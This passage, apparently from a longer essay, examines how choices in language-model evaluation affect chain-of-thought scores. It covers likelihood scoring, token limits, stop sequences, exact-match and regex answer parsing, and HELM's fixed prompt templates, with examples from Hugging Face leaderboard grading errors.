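With instruction-tuned models, even the most probable letter may not match the answer the model would write. These models often start a reply with some working or a phrase like "The correct answer is", so the first token is not a letter, though the software can still compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores "heavily" misrepresent what instruction-tuned models write and depend more on the prompt's format. *Look at the Text* (2024) found the written answers more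 robust when the researchers altered the questions, except in one model whose first tokens and written answers agreed. Both studies compared written answers only with first-token scores, so their results may not apply to the probabilities of full answers. They also matter less for GPT-3, a base model that had usually just read several examples ending in a bare answer.

### Why evaluators kept the rule

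Likelihood scoring had advantages in 2020. It takes little compute, and it gives the same result every time, apart from small numerical differences, whereas sampled chains vary from run to run. Nobody has to write a parser, because each score is already matched to an option. Biderman and colleagues explain that multiple-choice questions are the most common way around the problem of recognising a correct answer in free text.

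The rule also suits base models, which may not produce a usable answer. In an example from Hugging Face, a model's most probable next token is "Zygote", but the correct letter is the most probable of the four answer letters. The model gets a point if only the letters are compared, but not if its written reply is graded. Whether it deserves the point is debatable, and Hugging Face thought the rule might help weak models too much. But when a model often failed to answer in the expected form, the rule let researchers measure its knowledge separately from its ability to follow a format.

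For these reasons, likelihood scoring was a sensible way to test knowledge, and understandably nobody gave it up to try out reasoning. But it doesn't explain every use of direct answers. Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 write its answers to arithmetic problems, so the model could have written some steps first.

Many evaluators later had to abandon the rule because companies stopped giving them the necessary probabilities. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, switched to scoring the letter a model wrote for this reason, citing Anthropic's Claude 3 as an example. Claude 3 answered the few-shot prompts in full sentences, so they gave it the added instruction "Answer with only a single letter."

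## Output-token limits and stop sequences

In tests where the model writes its own answer, the evaluation software needs a rule for where the answer ends. A reasoning prompt can fail even in these tests, because the software may stop the model before it reaches the answer.

### How a reply ends

After each token, the software checks whether to continue. The model can end the reply by producing its end marker. Otherwise, the software ends it when a stop sequence appears in the text, the reply reaches the output-token limit, or the prompt and reply together fill the context window.

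A base model may not produce an end-of-text token after a short answer, because in a few-shot prompt another question follows every answer. Without a stop sequence, it may keep writing new questions until it reaches the output-token limit.

Since line breaks separate the examples, they are an obvious place to end a reply. Liang and colleagues generally used a line break as the stop sequence in HELM and found that it ended most replies. As a fail-safe, they added an output-token limit based on the length of the longest reference answer in each benchmark. They did not want to rely on the limit alone, because models split text into tokens differently. Five tokens could be five words for one model and five letters for another. But stop sequences can also cause errors, and in 2023 a badly chosen one distorted a public ranking's scores on the reading test DROP.

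Cost was another reason to keep replies short. Commercial providers charge by the token, and Liang and colleagues used about 12.2 billion tokens in 17.4 million queries. The expense kept them from testing OpenAI's models as fully as they had planned. But queries averaged about 700 tokens, most of which must have been prompt text, since most of the expected replies were short. Another 100 tokens of reasoning per query would have added about 1.7 billion tokens, or 14%. Running time would have grown by more than 14%, because models generate text more slowly than they process it.

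A higher limit would also have cost nothing by itself, because a reply that ends at a line break after two tokens costs the same whether the limit is 5 or 500. The tight limits saved money only on replies that would otherwise have run past them, including any that contained reasoning.

### The limits in HELM

Liang and colleagues print the settings for three kinds of task:

| Benchmark | Expected reply | Token limit | Stop sequence |
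|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (sample prompt) | One letter | 1 | Not listed |
| TruthfulQA | One letter | 5 | Line break |
| CNN/DailyMail | Summary of a news article | 128 | Closing brace |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and HELM runs it as a multiple-choice test. For the summaries, a closing brace works as the stop sequence because the prompt ends in "Summary: {" and the model should close the brace when it finishes. HELM's software could evidently handle long replies, but it allowed only one token on MMLU because the reference answer was a single letter.

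The same rule should have left room for reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Both datasets include worked solutions, and Liang and colleagues explain that the model imitates these steps. One solution in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K, first calculates that people drank 25 sodas, then on the next line subtracts these from the 36 that Tina started with to get 11. A token limit as long as the longest worked solution would rarely cut off a correct chain of thought.

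HELM's usual stop sequence would still have cut this reply off before the 11, so GSM8K needed a different one. HELM includes MATH twice, as "MATH" and as "MATH (chain-of-thoughts)". Liang and colleagues do not give token limits for either version, but the separate name suggests that models were expected to give only a final answer in the plain version.

On this evidence, the output limits mostly followed from the length of the reference answers. Models could write out steps when the reference answers contained them, but were limited to one letter when the reference answer was a letter. HELM came too late to explain the delay, but its settings show how a sensible rule for short answers unintentionally prevents models from writing out their reasoning.

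Some later HELM runs had looser settings. In June 2024, Stanford CRFM (2024), the research centre behind HELM, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on GSM8K under the label "stop=none", which presumably means no stop sequence applied. A run of Google's Gemma 7B four months earlier does not have this label. When Stanford CRFM tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on summaries of helpdesk calls, it allowed 512 tokens and set no stop sequences. Chat models often spread a reply over several lines, so stopping at the first line break would cut those replies short.

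### The egg problem under three settings

The table shows how much of the reasoned reply to the egg problem remains under a one-token limit, a five-token limit and a line-break stop sequence. Each number, word and symbol counts as one token, and the grader is assumed to be lenient, taking the last number in the text as the answer.

| Setting | Surviving text | Answer graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
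| One token | 4 | 4 | Wrong |
| Five tokens | 4 x 6 = 24 | 24 | Wrong |
| Line-break stop, reply on one line | 4 x 6 = 24 eggs. 24 - 5 = 19. The answer is 19. | 19 | Correct |
| Line-break stop, one step per line | 4 x 6 = 24 eggs. | 24 | Wrong |

The direct reply, "19", is correct under every setting.

When generation stops at the first line break, the grade depends on the layout of the reply. Few-shot examples that keep all their steps on one line would probably lead the model to do the same. A bare request to think step by step gives the model no layout to copy, and if the reply opens with a line break, the output is empty.

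The answer 24 is also more misleading than an empty reply, because an evaluator who saw only the extracted answers would probably blame the model's reasoning.

How much a limit lowers the score depends on how many replies it cuts off. Suppose that every unfinished reply counts as wrong, and that the unfinished replies would have been right as often as the finished ones. Then:

> measured accuracy = share of replies that finish × accuracy with full reasoning

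The reasoning prompt will appear to help only if the share of replies that finish exceeds the direct-answer accuracy divided by the accuracy with full reasoning.

This threshold differs widely between two benchmarks in Kojima and colleagues' results for text-davinci-002. On MultiArith, where reasoning raised the score from 17.7% to 78.7%, the prompt would still appear to help if only 23% of replies finished. On SVAMP, where the score rose from 58.8% to 62.1%, about 95% would have to finish. Under a limit of one or five tokens, almost no reasoned replies finish, so the prompt would appear to lower the score drastically on both benchmarks.

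An evaluator who had changed only the prompt would see a lower score with the same model, questions and software, and would naturally conclude that asking for reasoning hurts performance. Reading a few raw replies would reveal the mistake, because they would all break off partway through. It is hard to know whether anyone abandoned a reasoning prompt for this reason in 2020 or 2021, because researchers rarely publish quick trials that fail.

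### Measurements of truncated reasoning

The effect is easy to measure on current models. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 open models on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. They enforced each token budget in two ways. In the first, they cut the reply off at the limit. In the second, which they call early stopping, they interrupted the model 25 tokens before the limit, added the words "Time's Up! Therefore, the final answer is:" and let it use the remaining tokens to answer.

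Early stopping gave better results than a plain cut-off on both benchmarks until the budget was large enough for most replies to finish. Early stopping lets the model use what it has already worked out. In the egg problem, an interrupted model could still subtract 5 from 24, whereas a plain cut-off would leave 24 as the answer.

Sun and colleagues also compared a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning with one that asked for a quick answer followed by checking and revision. These are some of the GSM8K accuracies, in percent. The results for 50 and 150 tokens use early stopping.

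| Model | Answer first, 50 tokens | Step by step, 50 tokens | Answer first, 150 tokens | Step by step, 150 tokens | Step by step, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 57.6 | 36.2 | 88.8 | 56.3 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51.7 | 23.2 | 82.5 | 67.9 | 94.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 31.8 | 6.6 | 72.6 | 45.5 | 91.7 |
| gemma-2-9b | 39.8 | 14.3 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 87.7 |

At 50 tokens, the answer-first prompt did better for 27 of the 30 models, and the step-by-step prompt led by no more than 0.2 points for the other three. At 150 tokens, the answer-first prompt still did better for 24 models. Anyone who tested Mistral-Small only at 50 tokens would have found that the step-by-step prompt lowered its score by 25 points, but the model reached 91.7% with the same prompt when it had enough tokens to finish. Simply cutting off the output at the limit would probably have made the step-by-step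 prompt look even worse.

The comparison confirms that a reasoning prompt can lower the score when the output-token limit is too tight, and that the loss can be large. It differs somewhat from the comparison an evaluator would have made in 2021. The answer-first prompt lets the model revise its answer, so it is not a pure direct-answer prompt, and these models had far more training in following instructions than GPT-3.

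Even a limit of 4,096 tokens can be too low to show the benefit of training a model in long reasoning. With that limit, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, scored 78.6% on MATH500. Qwen-2.5-14B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size, scored 79.0%. When Sun and colleagues doubled the limit, the reasoning model's score rose to 87.4%. The 32-billion-parameter version rose from 79.8% to 86.0%, overtaking its ordinary counterpart's 81.0%.

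The ordinary models were not run with 8,192 tokens. They tend to write shorter solutions, so they would probably have gained little. On GSM8K, doubling the limit changed none of the six reasoning models' scores, presumably because the problems are easier and the chains of thought shorter. Whether a limit is high enough therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark, and a limit that was harmless for one generation of models can distort the results of the next.

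One remedy is to remove the limit as far as possible. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested 19 open models on five benchmarks and let each reply run to the full length of the model's context window, so that replies would end when the model finished and not because of "arbitrary length constraints". They reported accuracy together with the computation each model used.

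### The case for limits

Users often have their own limits on time or money. Sun and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to choose an action within a fixed time. A company that pays for millions of replies will care about their length. Prucs and colleagues argue that accuracy alone misleads such users because it ignores how much computation a model uses.

The best model can also change with the token limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen-2.5-72B scored 83.2% on MATH500 and Qwen-2.5-32B scored 81.0%. With 200 tokens and the best of three prompts for each model, the 72B model scored 58.0% and the 32B model scored 60.4%. The smaller model, which is also cheaper to run, is therefore the better choice for a user who needs short replies, but a test without a limit would favor the larger one.

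A short token limit may also preserve much of the accuracy. With the answer-first prompt, Qwen-2.5-32B reached 88.8% on GSM8K within 150 tokens, seven points below its score with a limit 27 times as high. Prucs and colleagues found that the gains from more computation level off, sooner on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. On MMLU, direct answers nearly match chain of thought except where an equals sign appears in the question or the reply, according to *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, so a short limit loses little on most of that exam.

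Cutting off the longest replies may also do less harm than the formula above implies. Prucs and colleagues found that wrong answers took more computation than right ones in 97% of the models they tested, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Many of the replies a limit cuts off would therefore have been wrong anyway. This helps little when the limit is so tight that it also cuts off correct replies, as a one-token limit does on a calculation problem.

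These arguments support a token budget that reflects what some user can afford and that the evaluator reports with the score. Liang and colleagues set HELM's one-token and five-token limits for a different purpose, to stop runaway text. They based the limits on the length of the reference answer, which is a poor guide to how much a model needs to write to reach that answer.

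## Exact matching and answer parsing

A program has to grade each completed reply. Exact match, which accepts only the reference answer, suited GPT-3's arithmetic tests because the examples led the model to write just a number. A reply that showed its working would have scored zero, even if the working was correct.

### What counts as the same answer

Many benchmarks relax the rule slightly. The exact-match rule in *SQuAD* (2016), a widely used reading test, ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2023), which takes most of its metrics from HELM, defines HELM's version, quasi-exact match, as a match after the software lowercases both texts and removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces. Under this rule, "19." is marked correct on the egg problem, but "19 eggs" and "nineteen" still fail. A looser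 rule, quasi-prefix exact match, accepts any cleaned output that begins with the reference answer, so it accepts "19 eggs" but also the wrong answer "190".

People lose points under these rules too. SQuAD's developers collected several human answers to each question and graded one person's answer against the others. Only 77.0% matched, and most mismatches came from inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Human testers of *Quasar* (2017), another question-answering benchmark, lost points for entering "0" instead of "zero". Quasar's developers admitted that their metrics were far from perfect but thought that comparisons between systems might still be meaningful. That defence is fair only if every system loses about the same number of points to wording, so it fails when a reasoning prompt that produces paragraphs is compared with a direct-answer prompt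 that produces bare numbers.

More clean-up of answers can introduce scoring errors. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), an Indonesian benchmark on clinical nutrition, used SQuAD's clean-up, which deleted the "A" from "vitamin A". Exact match then treated "vitamin A" and "vitamin" as the same answer. Of the 911 reference answers, 67 contain "a" as a separate word. Deleting all punctuation can also turn 1.9 into 19.

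### The egg reply under four rules

With an answer parser, only the answer has to match. The table applies four rules to three replies to the egg problem. All three replies reach the correct answer.

| Reply | Whole string | First number | Last number | Text after "the answer is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Correct | 19, correct | 19, correct | Nothing found |
| 4 x 6 = 24 eggs. 24 - 5 = 19. The answer is 19. | No match | 4, wrong | 19, correct | 19, correct |
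| 4 x 6 = 24 and 24 - 5 = 19, so 19 of the 24 eggs are left. | No match | 4, wrong | 24, wrong | Nothing found |

No rule gets all three right. Quasi-exact match doesn't help the longer replies either, because its clean-up removes commas and capitals but leaves the working.

A parser for direct-answer prompts can sensibly take the first number in the output, because a base model may invent another question after answering, and the last number could belong to that question. With a reasoning prompt, the first number usually comes from an intermediate step, so the last is more likely to be the answer. An evaluator who switched to reasoning prompts therefore also had to change the parser to take the last number.

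The last-number rule remains in use. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) applies it to 1,000 GSM8K questions and calls the resulting criterion intentionally strict. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses a more careful procedure. Its parser takes the last bold text, or the last number if nothing is bold, and the researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 check that the parser had extracted the intended answer.

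### How researchers made reasoning gradable

One method is to end every worked example in the prompt with the same phrase, such as "The answer is 19." A model that follows the pattern will end its own reply that way. The parser looks for that phrase and needs a fallback for replies that lack it. For few-shot prompts, Kojima and colleagues took the text after "The answer is". If the phrase was missing, they searched backwards for the answer from the end of the reply. For zero-shot prompts, they searched forwards.

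GSM8K's developers ended each reference solution with four hash signs (####) and the final number, a layout that a model can copy after seeing such solutions. The grader must then split both the reference solution and the model's reply at this marker before comparing the numbers. The reply must also reach the marker before a stop sequence ends it. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the company's public ranking ended GSM8K replies at a colon, which unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models. A reply that introduced its last calculation with a colon would have ended before the marker.

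Kojima and colleagues' two-prompt method needs no examples, and the evaluator can fit the second prompt to the type of question. For multiple choice, the second prompt ends in "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and the parser takes the first capital letter. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) kept the second prompt. In its example, the model's reasoning ends in "125 + 498 = 623 pounds", and the second prompt gets the reply "623". The method requires a second run on every question, and the software has to save the first output and build a new prompt around it.

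All three methods were feasible in 2020, and the parsers need only a few lines of code, but each method required changing the software as well as the prompt.

The extraction phrase can also distort the comparison between prompts. In Coin Flip, a coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to work out whether it is still heads up. With the phrases Kojima and colleagues fitted to each answer format, reasoning raised the score from 12.8% to 91.4%. With the plain phrase "The answer is", it rose from 53.8% to 87.8%. The gain shrinks from 79 points to 34, mostly because the direct-answer score is higher with the plain phrase. A score of 12.8% is far below chance on a yes-or-no question, so many of the direct replies were probably not in a form the parser could use. On Date Understanding, which asks the model to infer a date, the plain phrase instead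 gave the larger gain, 28 points compared with 18 for the fitted phrase.

### Faults in a public ranking

Two cases of grading errors in Hugging Face's ranking are well documented. In late 2023, the company added DROP, the reading test that requires some counting or arithmetic, and most models scored below 10 out of 100. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* attributes the low scores to two faults.

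One error was in how the software standardised numbers. It split each text at spaces and a few other separators, converted any piece that was a number into a standard form, so that 10 became 10.0, and then compared the pieces. It did not treat a line break as a separator. If the correct answer was 10 and the model wrote "10", a line break and the word "Passage", the software treated "10" and "Passage" as one piece, did not recognise it as a number and left it unchanged. A later step removed the line break, but the number conversion had already run, so the software compared "10" with "10.0" and gave the correct answer no credit.

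The other fault was a full stop used as the stop sequence. It cut 12.25 down to 12, and no model got a single decimal answer right. It also penalised models for following the examples. A good model wrote its answer and then, as the pattern suggested, began a new passage, which ran on until its first full stop. DROP's main score, F1, measures how many words the reply and the reference share and falls with every extra word. For a one-word answer followed by n unwanted words, it works out as:

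> F1 = 2 ÷ (n + 2)

On DROP, adding twenty unwanted words to a perfect answer reduces its score to 9 out of 100. When Hugging Face cut the saved replies at the first line break and graded them again, the new scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks. But this could not restore the missing decimals, and Hugging Face estimated that a proper correction would require rerunning more than half of the examples. The full update had already taken eight years of GPU time, much of it spent on DROP, so Hugging Face removed the benchmark instead. These problems occurred even though the evaluation library had closely followed DROP's official code.

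The second case involved worked solutions. The ranking's later version included 1,324 of the hardest problems from MATH, with five examples in each prompt, and the model had to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes pointed to a large gap between the maths scores of base and instruction-tuned models. The ranking's maintainers replied that the instruction-tuned models did not follow the format of the examples.

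Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company regraded all 3,751 submitted models with a better parser. The old parser had failed at extracting answers, interpreting them, and comparing them with the reference. It found no answer in "Concluding he has 5 cars" when the 5 was in a LaTeX box, a standard way to mark a result in mathematical typesetting. It read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0. Even when it read an answer correctly, it treated k = 1 and 1 as different answers.

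The new parser found 61 more correct answers per model on average, or 4.66 points, but the effect was very uneven. Scores more than doubled for models in Alibaba's Qwen family and almost tripled for DeepSeek's, which usually put their answers in a box. Some models rose nearly 90 points on a single topic, and many climbed 200 places or more in the overall ranking, although the top four stayed the same. These models had written out their reasoning and often reached the right answer, but the grader had marked it wrong.

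### How often parsers fail

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured the problem across 36 open instruction-tuned models and 15 benchmarks in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They let the models reason but told them to finish with "Final answer:" and the answer. A regular expression (regex), a pattern for finding text, then searched for that line. They used a language model to judge which answers were actually correct, and it agreed with human graders on 97.5% of 3,212 annotations.

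These are some of the shares of replies, in percent, in which the regex found no answer:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-2 135M | 97.6 | 40.6 | 68.2 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1 | 6.3 | 54.1 |
| Falcon-3 1B | 5.5 | 59.9 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6.3 |

The parser could not read at least 97.6% of the replies from SmolLM-2 135M, the smallest model, on each of the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Larger models usually did better, but the parser failed on Llama-3 70B's replies to nine out of ten MATH problems, far more often than on those of the 8B model in the same family. Some failures on hard problems may have occurred because replies hit the 2,048-token limit before the closing line.

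A high failure rate does not always hide much ability. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also report how many points each model lost because of unreadable replies. Dividing that loss by the failure rate gives the share of unreadable replies that were correct. For SmolLM-2 135M on MMLU, that share is 22.0 ÷ 97.6, or about 23%. Guessing among four options would give roughly the same result, so the parser hid almost no ability. For Llama-3 70B on MATH, the share is 71.5 ÷ 92.1, or about 78%, so the parser hid most of what the model could do.

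An answer can be graded unfairly even when the regex finds the answer line. On MMLU, Qwen-3 32B almost always wrote a line that the regex could find, but it still lost 27.9 points because the text on that line did not match the reference. It fell 19 places among the 36 models, while Gemma-3 12B lost no points and rose six places.

An evaluator could try to solve this by telling the model to write only the answer line. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that this instruction lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Models averaged 43.1% when they could write only the answer line, compared with 73.6% when they could reason first and end with it. They also averaged 73.6% with no format instruction, so requiring a fixed last line did not itself lower the average. Answer-only replies are the easiest to parse, which may be one reason evaluators settled on direct-answer prompts.

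### The same reasoning under different parsers

Reasoning models put more text in front of the parser. Jo and colleagues compared several ways of extracting answers from five such models. Their GSM8K results include these accuracies, in percent:

| Extraction method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pattern | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Looser pattern | 33.3 | 19.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
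| Many variants of "the answer is" | 89.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| Answer format requested in the prompt | 93.5 | 88.6 | 54.8 | 85.8 |
| Second prompt ending in "Answer:" | 95.0 | 91.1 | 76.0 | 91.1 |

The first two patterns come with EleutherAI's evaluation library. An evaluator who looked only at the strict scores would conclude that these models cannot do school mathematics. Qwen3-32B appears much weaker than two models a quarter of its size under the looser pattern, but it ranks first with the second prompt.

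On MMLU, where models choose among lettered options, the parsers sometimes extracted the wrong letter. In one reply, a rule that took the last single capital letter picked up the "C" from a unit of measurement. Questions that ask which statement is not correct also caused errors, because the parser could extract an option that the model had called correct while working through the list.

These errors also affect estimates of how much reasoning helps. With the second prompt, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score by 8.7 points over likelihood scoring without reasoning, but with the best of the hand-written rules the gain was 3.7 points. Part of the difference could come from new answers the model produced in the second run, but when Jo and colleagues checked 300 replies on which the two methods disagreed, the second prompt matched the human reading far more often. For the other four models,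 the methods differed by less, between 1.2 and 4.0 points.

Whole-string matching in 2020 would have been stricter than any of these rules, because a parser might still find the answer in a page of reasoning.

### When lenient grading credits wrong answers

Lenient grading also produces errors. If the correct answer is 19, the last-number rule gives full marks for "It could be 24 or 19", which doesn't commit to either number. Math-Verify accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which is close enough for most purposes but not equal. Even the regex in the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues was sometimes too lenient. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score for the model Apertus 8B was 5.8 points higher than the judge's.

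A model can replace the parser as the judge of answers, but models vary greatly in how reliably they judge. Jo and colleagues had models grade answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Qwen3-32B accepted only 3.1% of its own answers, although 55.3% matched one of the accepted answers after a second prompt. R1-Llama-8B accepted 93.1% of its own, although only 24.1% matched by the same method. Human checks confirmed that the first judge was rejecting correct answers and that the second tended to judge answers correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that their judge agreed closely with humans, but that result covers only their judge and tasks, so another study would need its own check.

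A badly formatted answer can also reasonably be counted as a failure. Software that passes a model's output to another program needs the right format every time, and a model that fails to follow a clear instruction about its last line has made a real error. This argument was especially strong in 2020, because the GPT-3 paper was about whether a model could pick up a task from examples, and the form of the answer is part of the task. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important ability but argue that it should not distort measurements of knowledge or mathematics. That seems right, because a single score that mixes the two abilities measures both poorly. It is especially misleading for reasoning prompts, which can improve the mathematics and spoil the format in the same reply.

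### Reporting format failures separately

A study can avoid the confusion by sorting replies into correct, wrong and unreadable, and publishing all three counts. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a model gets 60 right and 15 wrong, and the parser can't read the other 25 replies. Three figures follow:

> score with unreadable replies counted as wrong = 60 ÷ 100 = 60%
>
> accuracy on readable replies = 60 ÷ (60 + 15) = 80%
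>
> highest possible accuracy = (60 + 25) ÷ 100 = 85%

Researchers still differ over which figure to use. *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) counts a multiple-choice reply with no valid option as incorrect, which corresponds to the 60%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) excludes truncated replies and others that its graders could not assess. It reports that these made up 1,682 of 63,876 records (2.6%) and states that its results describe only the rest. The choice hardly matters with so few exclusions, but it matters a lot with 25%, and the 80% could be too high if the model tends to break the answer format on problems it cannot solve.

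Someone has to read a sample of the replies that the parser could not read, because the parsing failure rate does not show how many of them are correct. *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025) includes a "No error" category in its table of errors for correct answers that the grader marked wrong because of a parsing mistake or a faulty reference answer.

A study that compares prompts needs the three counts for each prompt. If a reasoning prompt lowers the score and raises the number of wrong answers, the reasoning may well be at fault. If it raises the number of unreadable replies instead, the evaluator should repair the parser and regrade the saved outputs, which requires no new model runs.

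## One template for every model in standard suites

An evaluator testing one model can adjust the examples, output limit and parser to suit it. In a suite that tests many models, adjusting these for one model may make its comparison with the others less fair. HELM's developers therefore gave every model the same prompts, which were direct-answer prompts on most question-answering benchmarks.

### The gaps HELM set out to fill

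Liang and colleagues looked up which datasets researchers had used to evaluate more than 40 language models. On average, a model had results on about three of HELM's 16 core benchmarks (17.9%). The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no evaluation datasets in common. The team found no public results for several commercial models.

Even when two models had scores on the same benchmark, the conditions often differed. On HellaSwag, T5's published score came from a model fine-tuned for the task, while GPT-3's came from prompting. Prompted scores were not always comparable either, because the prompts varied in their details.

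HELM raised the average coverage to 96.0%. Its developers ran 30 models from 12 organisations on the same benchmarks with the same prompts, which contained five solved examples, or fewer if five did not fit. The missing 4% was due to technical faults, such as models failing to return the probabilities a benchmark needed.

### Scenario, adaptation and metric

HELM divides an evaluation into three parts. The scenario is the task, in the form of a list of questions with reference answers. The adaptation is the procedure that turns a general model into a system for answering those questions, for example a few-shot prompt or further training. The metric measures how good the answers are. For the egg problem, the scenario contains the question and the reference answer "19". The adaptation supplies the five solved problems, the word "Answer:" and the output-token limit, and the metric could be exact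 match. In symbols:

> score = metric(adaptation(model), scenario)

To compare models, Liang and colleagues kept everything on the right the same except the model.

HELM's standard run used only one adaptation, or way of applying a model to a task, which was five-example prompting. A reasoning prompt is a different adaptation, so it fell outside the standard run. Liang and colleagues list chain of thought under "Missing adaptation", next to methods that retrain some or all of a model's weights, and warn that more sophisticated prompting could lead to "qualitatively different findings".

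"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) varied other parts of the prompt, such as the layout and the number of examples (from 0 to 16), but it included a separate chain-of-thought version only for MATH.

One reason HELM did not search for better prompts was its decision to "treat prompts as user behavior". On this view, developers should build models that all respond well to the same plain requests, so that people don't have to find the wording that suits each model. That is a sensible goal, but HELM's own prompts fit it poorly, because few people type five solved examples before asking a question. A request to think step by step is much closer to how people write, and it is the same for every model. Base models might have ignored the request, but HELM could have given them worked examples that showed the reasoning.

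### Where HELM's models did write steps

Under HELM's definitions, MATH with and without a chain of thought is one scenario with two adaptations, but Liang and colleagues count the two versions separately among the 12 scenarios in their reasoning results. The same two OpenAI models stood out on both versions: code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on program code as well as text, and text-davinci-002 behind it. The reasoning prompt therefore did not change which models led, although it could still have changed the scores considerably.

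HELM's only version of GSM8K included worked solutions in its examples. Code-davinci-002 scored 52.1%, text-davinci-002 scored 35.0%, and no other model scored above 16%. These are chain-of-thought scores, though HELM does not label them that way, so they are not evidence of what direct-answer prompts miss.

HELM treated its puzzles from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) differently, running them as multiple-choice questions with no room for written steps. A typical puzzle gives a list of conditions for seating several people at tables and asks which of five arrangements is possible. Most people would need to make notes to solve it. Most models scored around 20%, the same as guessing. It is uncertain how much written steps would have helped the models of 2022, but a score at chance level under these conditions is weak evidence that they could not reason.

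The two code models, one of which was HELM's best at mathematics, scored 0% on both the LSAT puzzles and LegalSupport, where the task is to choose which of two court cases better supports an argument. Random guessing would score far higher, so their replies were probably not in a form the grader accepted.

### The case for a fixed template

If every developer chose its own prompt, a higher score could mean a better model or just more work on the prompt. A fixed template removes that doubt. It also makes a suite much easier to check. Liang and colleagues published every prompt and reply for anyone to inspect.

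Cost also favors a single template. HELM's 4,939 runs took about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and 19,500 hours of GPU time for open ones. A second full set of runs with reasoning prompts would probably have required at least as much again. Searching for the best of ten prompts for each model would have multiplied both figures by about ten.

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) argues that researchers often reported that a model had learned a task from a handful of examples when they had used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. If someone tries 50 prompts on 1,000 solved problems and keeps the best one, the score depends on all 1,000, even if the final prompt contains only five examples. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only the few examples the model was supposed to learn from, the results were barely better than with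 a randomly picked prompt, and much worse than with prompts chosen using the larger set. Liang and colleagues cite this work as a reason for using the same examples for every question in a benchmark.

This is a strong objection to tuning a prompt for each model and benchmark, but a weaker one to adding a single published, general phrase, because that requires no labelled examples from the benchmark under test. Worked examples fall in between. They require no search, but each gives the model more information than a bare answer does, so a careful report would mention them.

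All of these are reasons to choose one template in advance and use it for every model. They apply equally to a template that asks for reasoning and one that asks for an immediate answer. Scores from a fixed reasoning prompt would be just as comparable and as easy to reproduce, though getting them would take more compute.

### The same prompt can be a different test

A shared prompt gives every model the same text, but developers train models for different kinds of input. Liang and colleagues concede part of this point. They tested T0++, a model from the BigScience research project, with five examples, although its developers had designed it for prompts without examples. They also prompted T5, which Google had not designed to learn from examples in a prompt or to follow instructions.

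In practice, the models did not always receive the same prompt. T5 accepts only 512 tokens at once. An LSAT example averages about 170 tokens, so five examples and a test question need roughly 1,020. T5 would have had room for about two examples plus the question, while most of the other models could fit all five.

HELM's own experiments show that a model's score can depend heavily on how well the prompt suits it. With one layout, the Anthropic model scored 67.3% on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. The same layout cut the score of BigScience's BLOOM from about 60% to 8.5%. The choice of examples could also matter. On the same benchmark, the original GPT-3 scored 37.6, 61.1 and 63.6 out of 100 with three different sets of five examples. Such a large gap was unusual. For 24 of 28 models, the typical gap between the best and worst sets was below three points.

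In *Challenges in evaluating AI systems*, Ganguli, Schiefer and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) write that the company had trained its Claude models on dialogues with a label before each speaker's turn, and that the models could behave oddly without the labels. HELM left the labels out to stay consistent with its other prompts, and they conclude that this gave a misleading impression of Claude's performance. Anthropic has an interest in higher scores for Claude, but the complaint is specific, easy to check, and consistent with what Liang and colleagues found when they varied the layout.

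To fix this, they recommended that developers state how others should evaluate their models. This would have helped with T0++ and Claude. But it would also let each developer choose the conditions that favor its own model, and anyone comparing models would then have to account for several sets of conditions.

### Gemini and GPT-4 on MMLU

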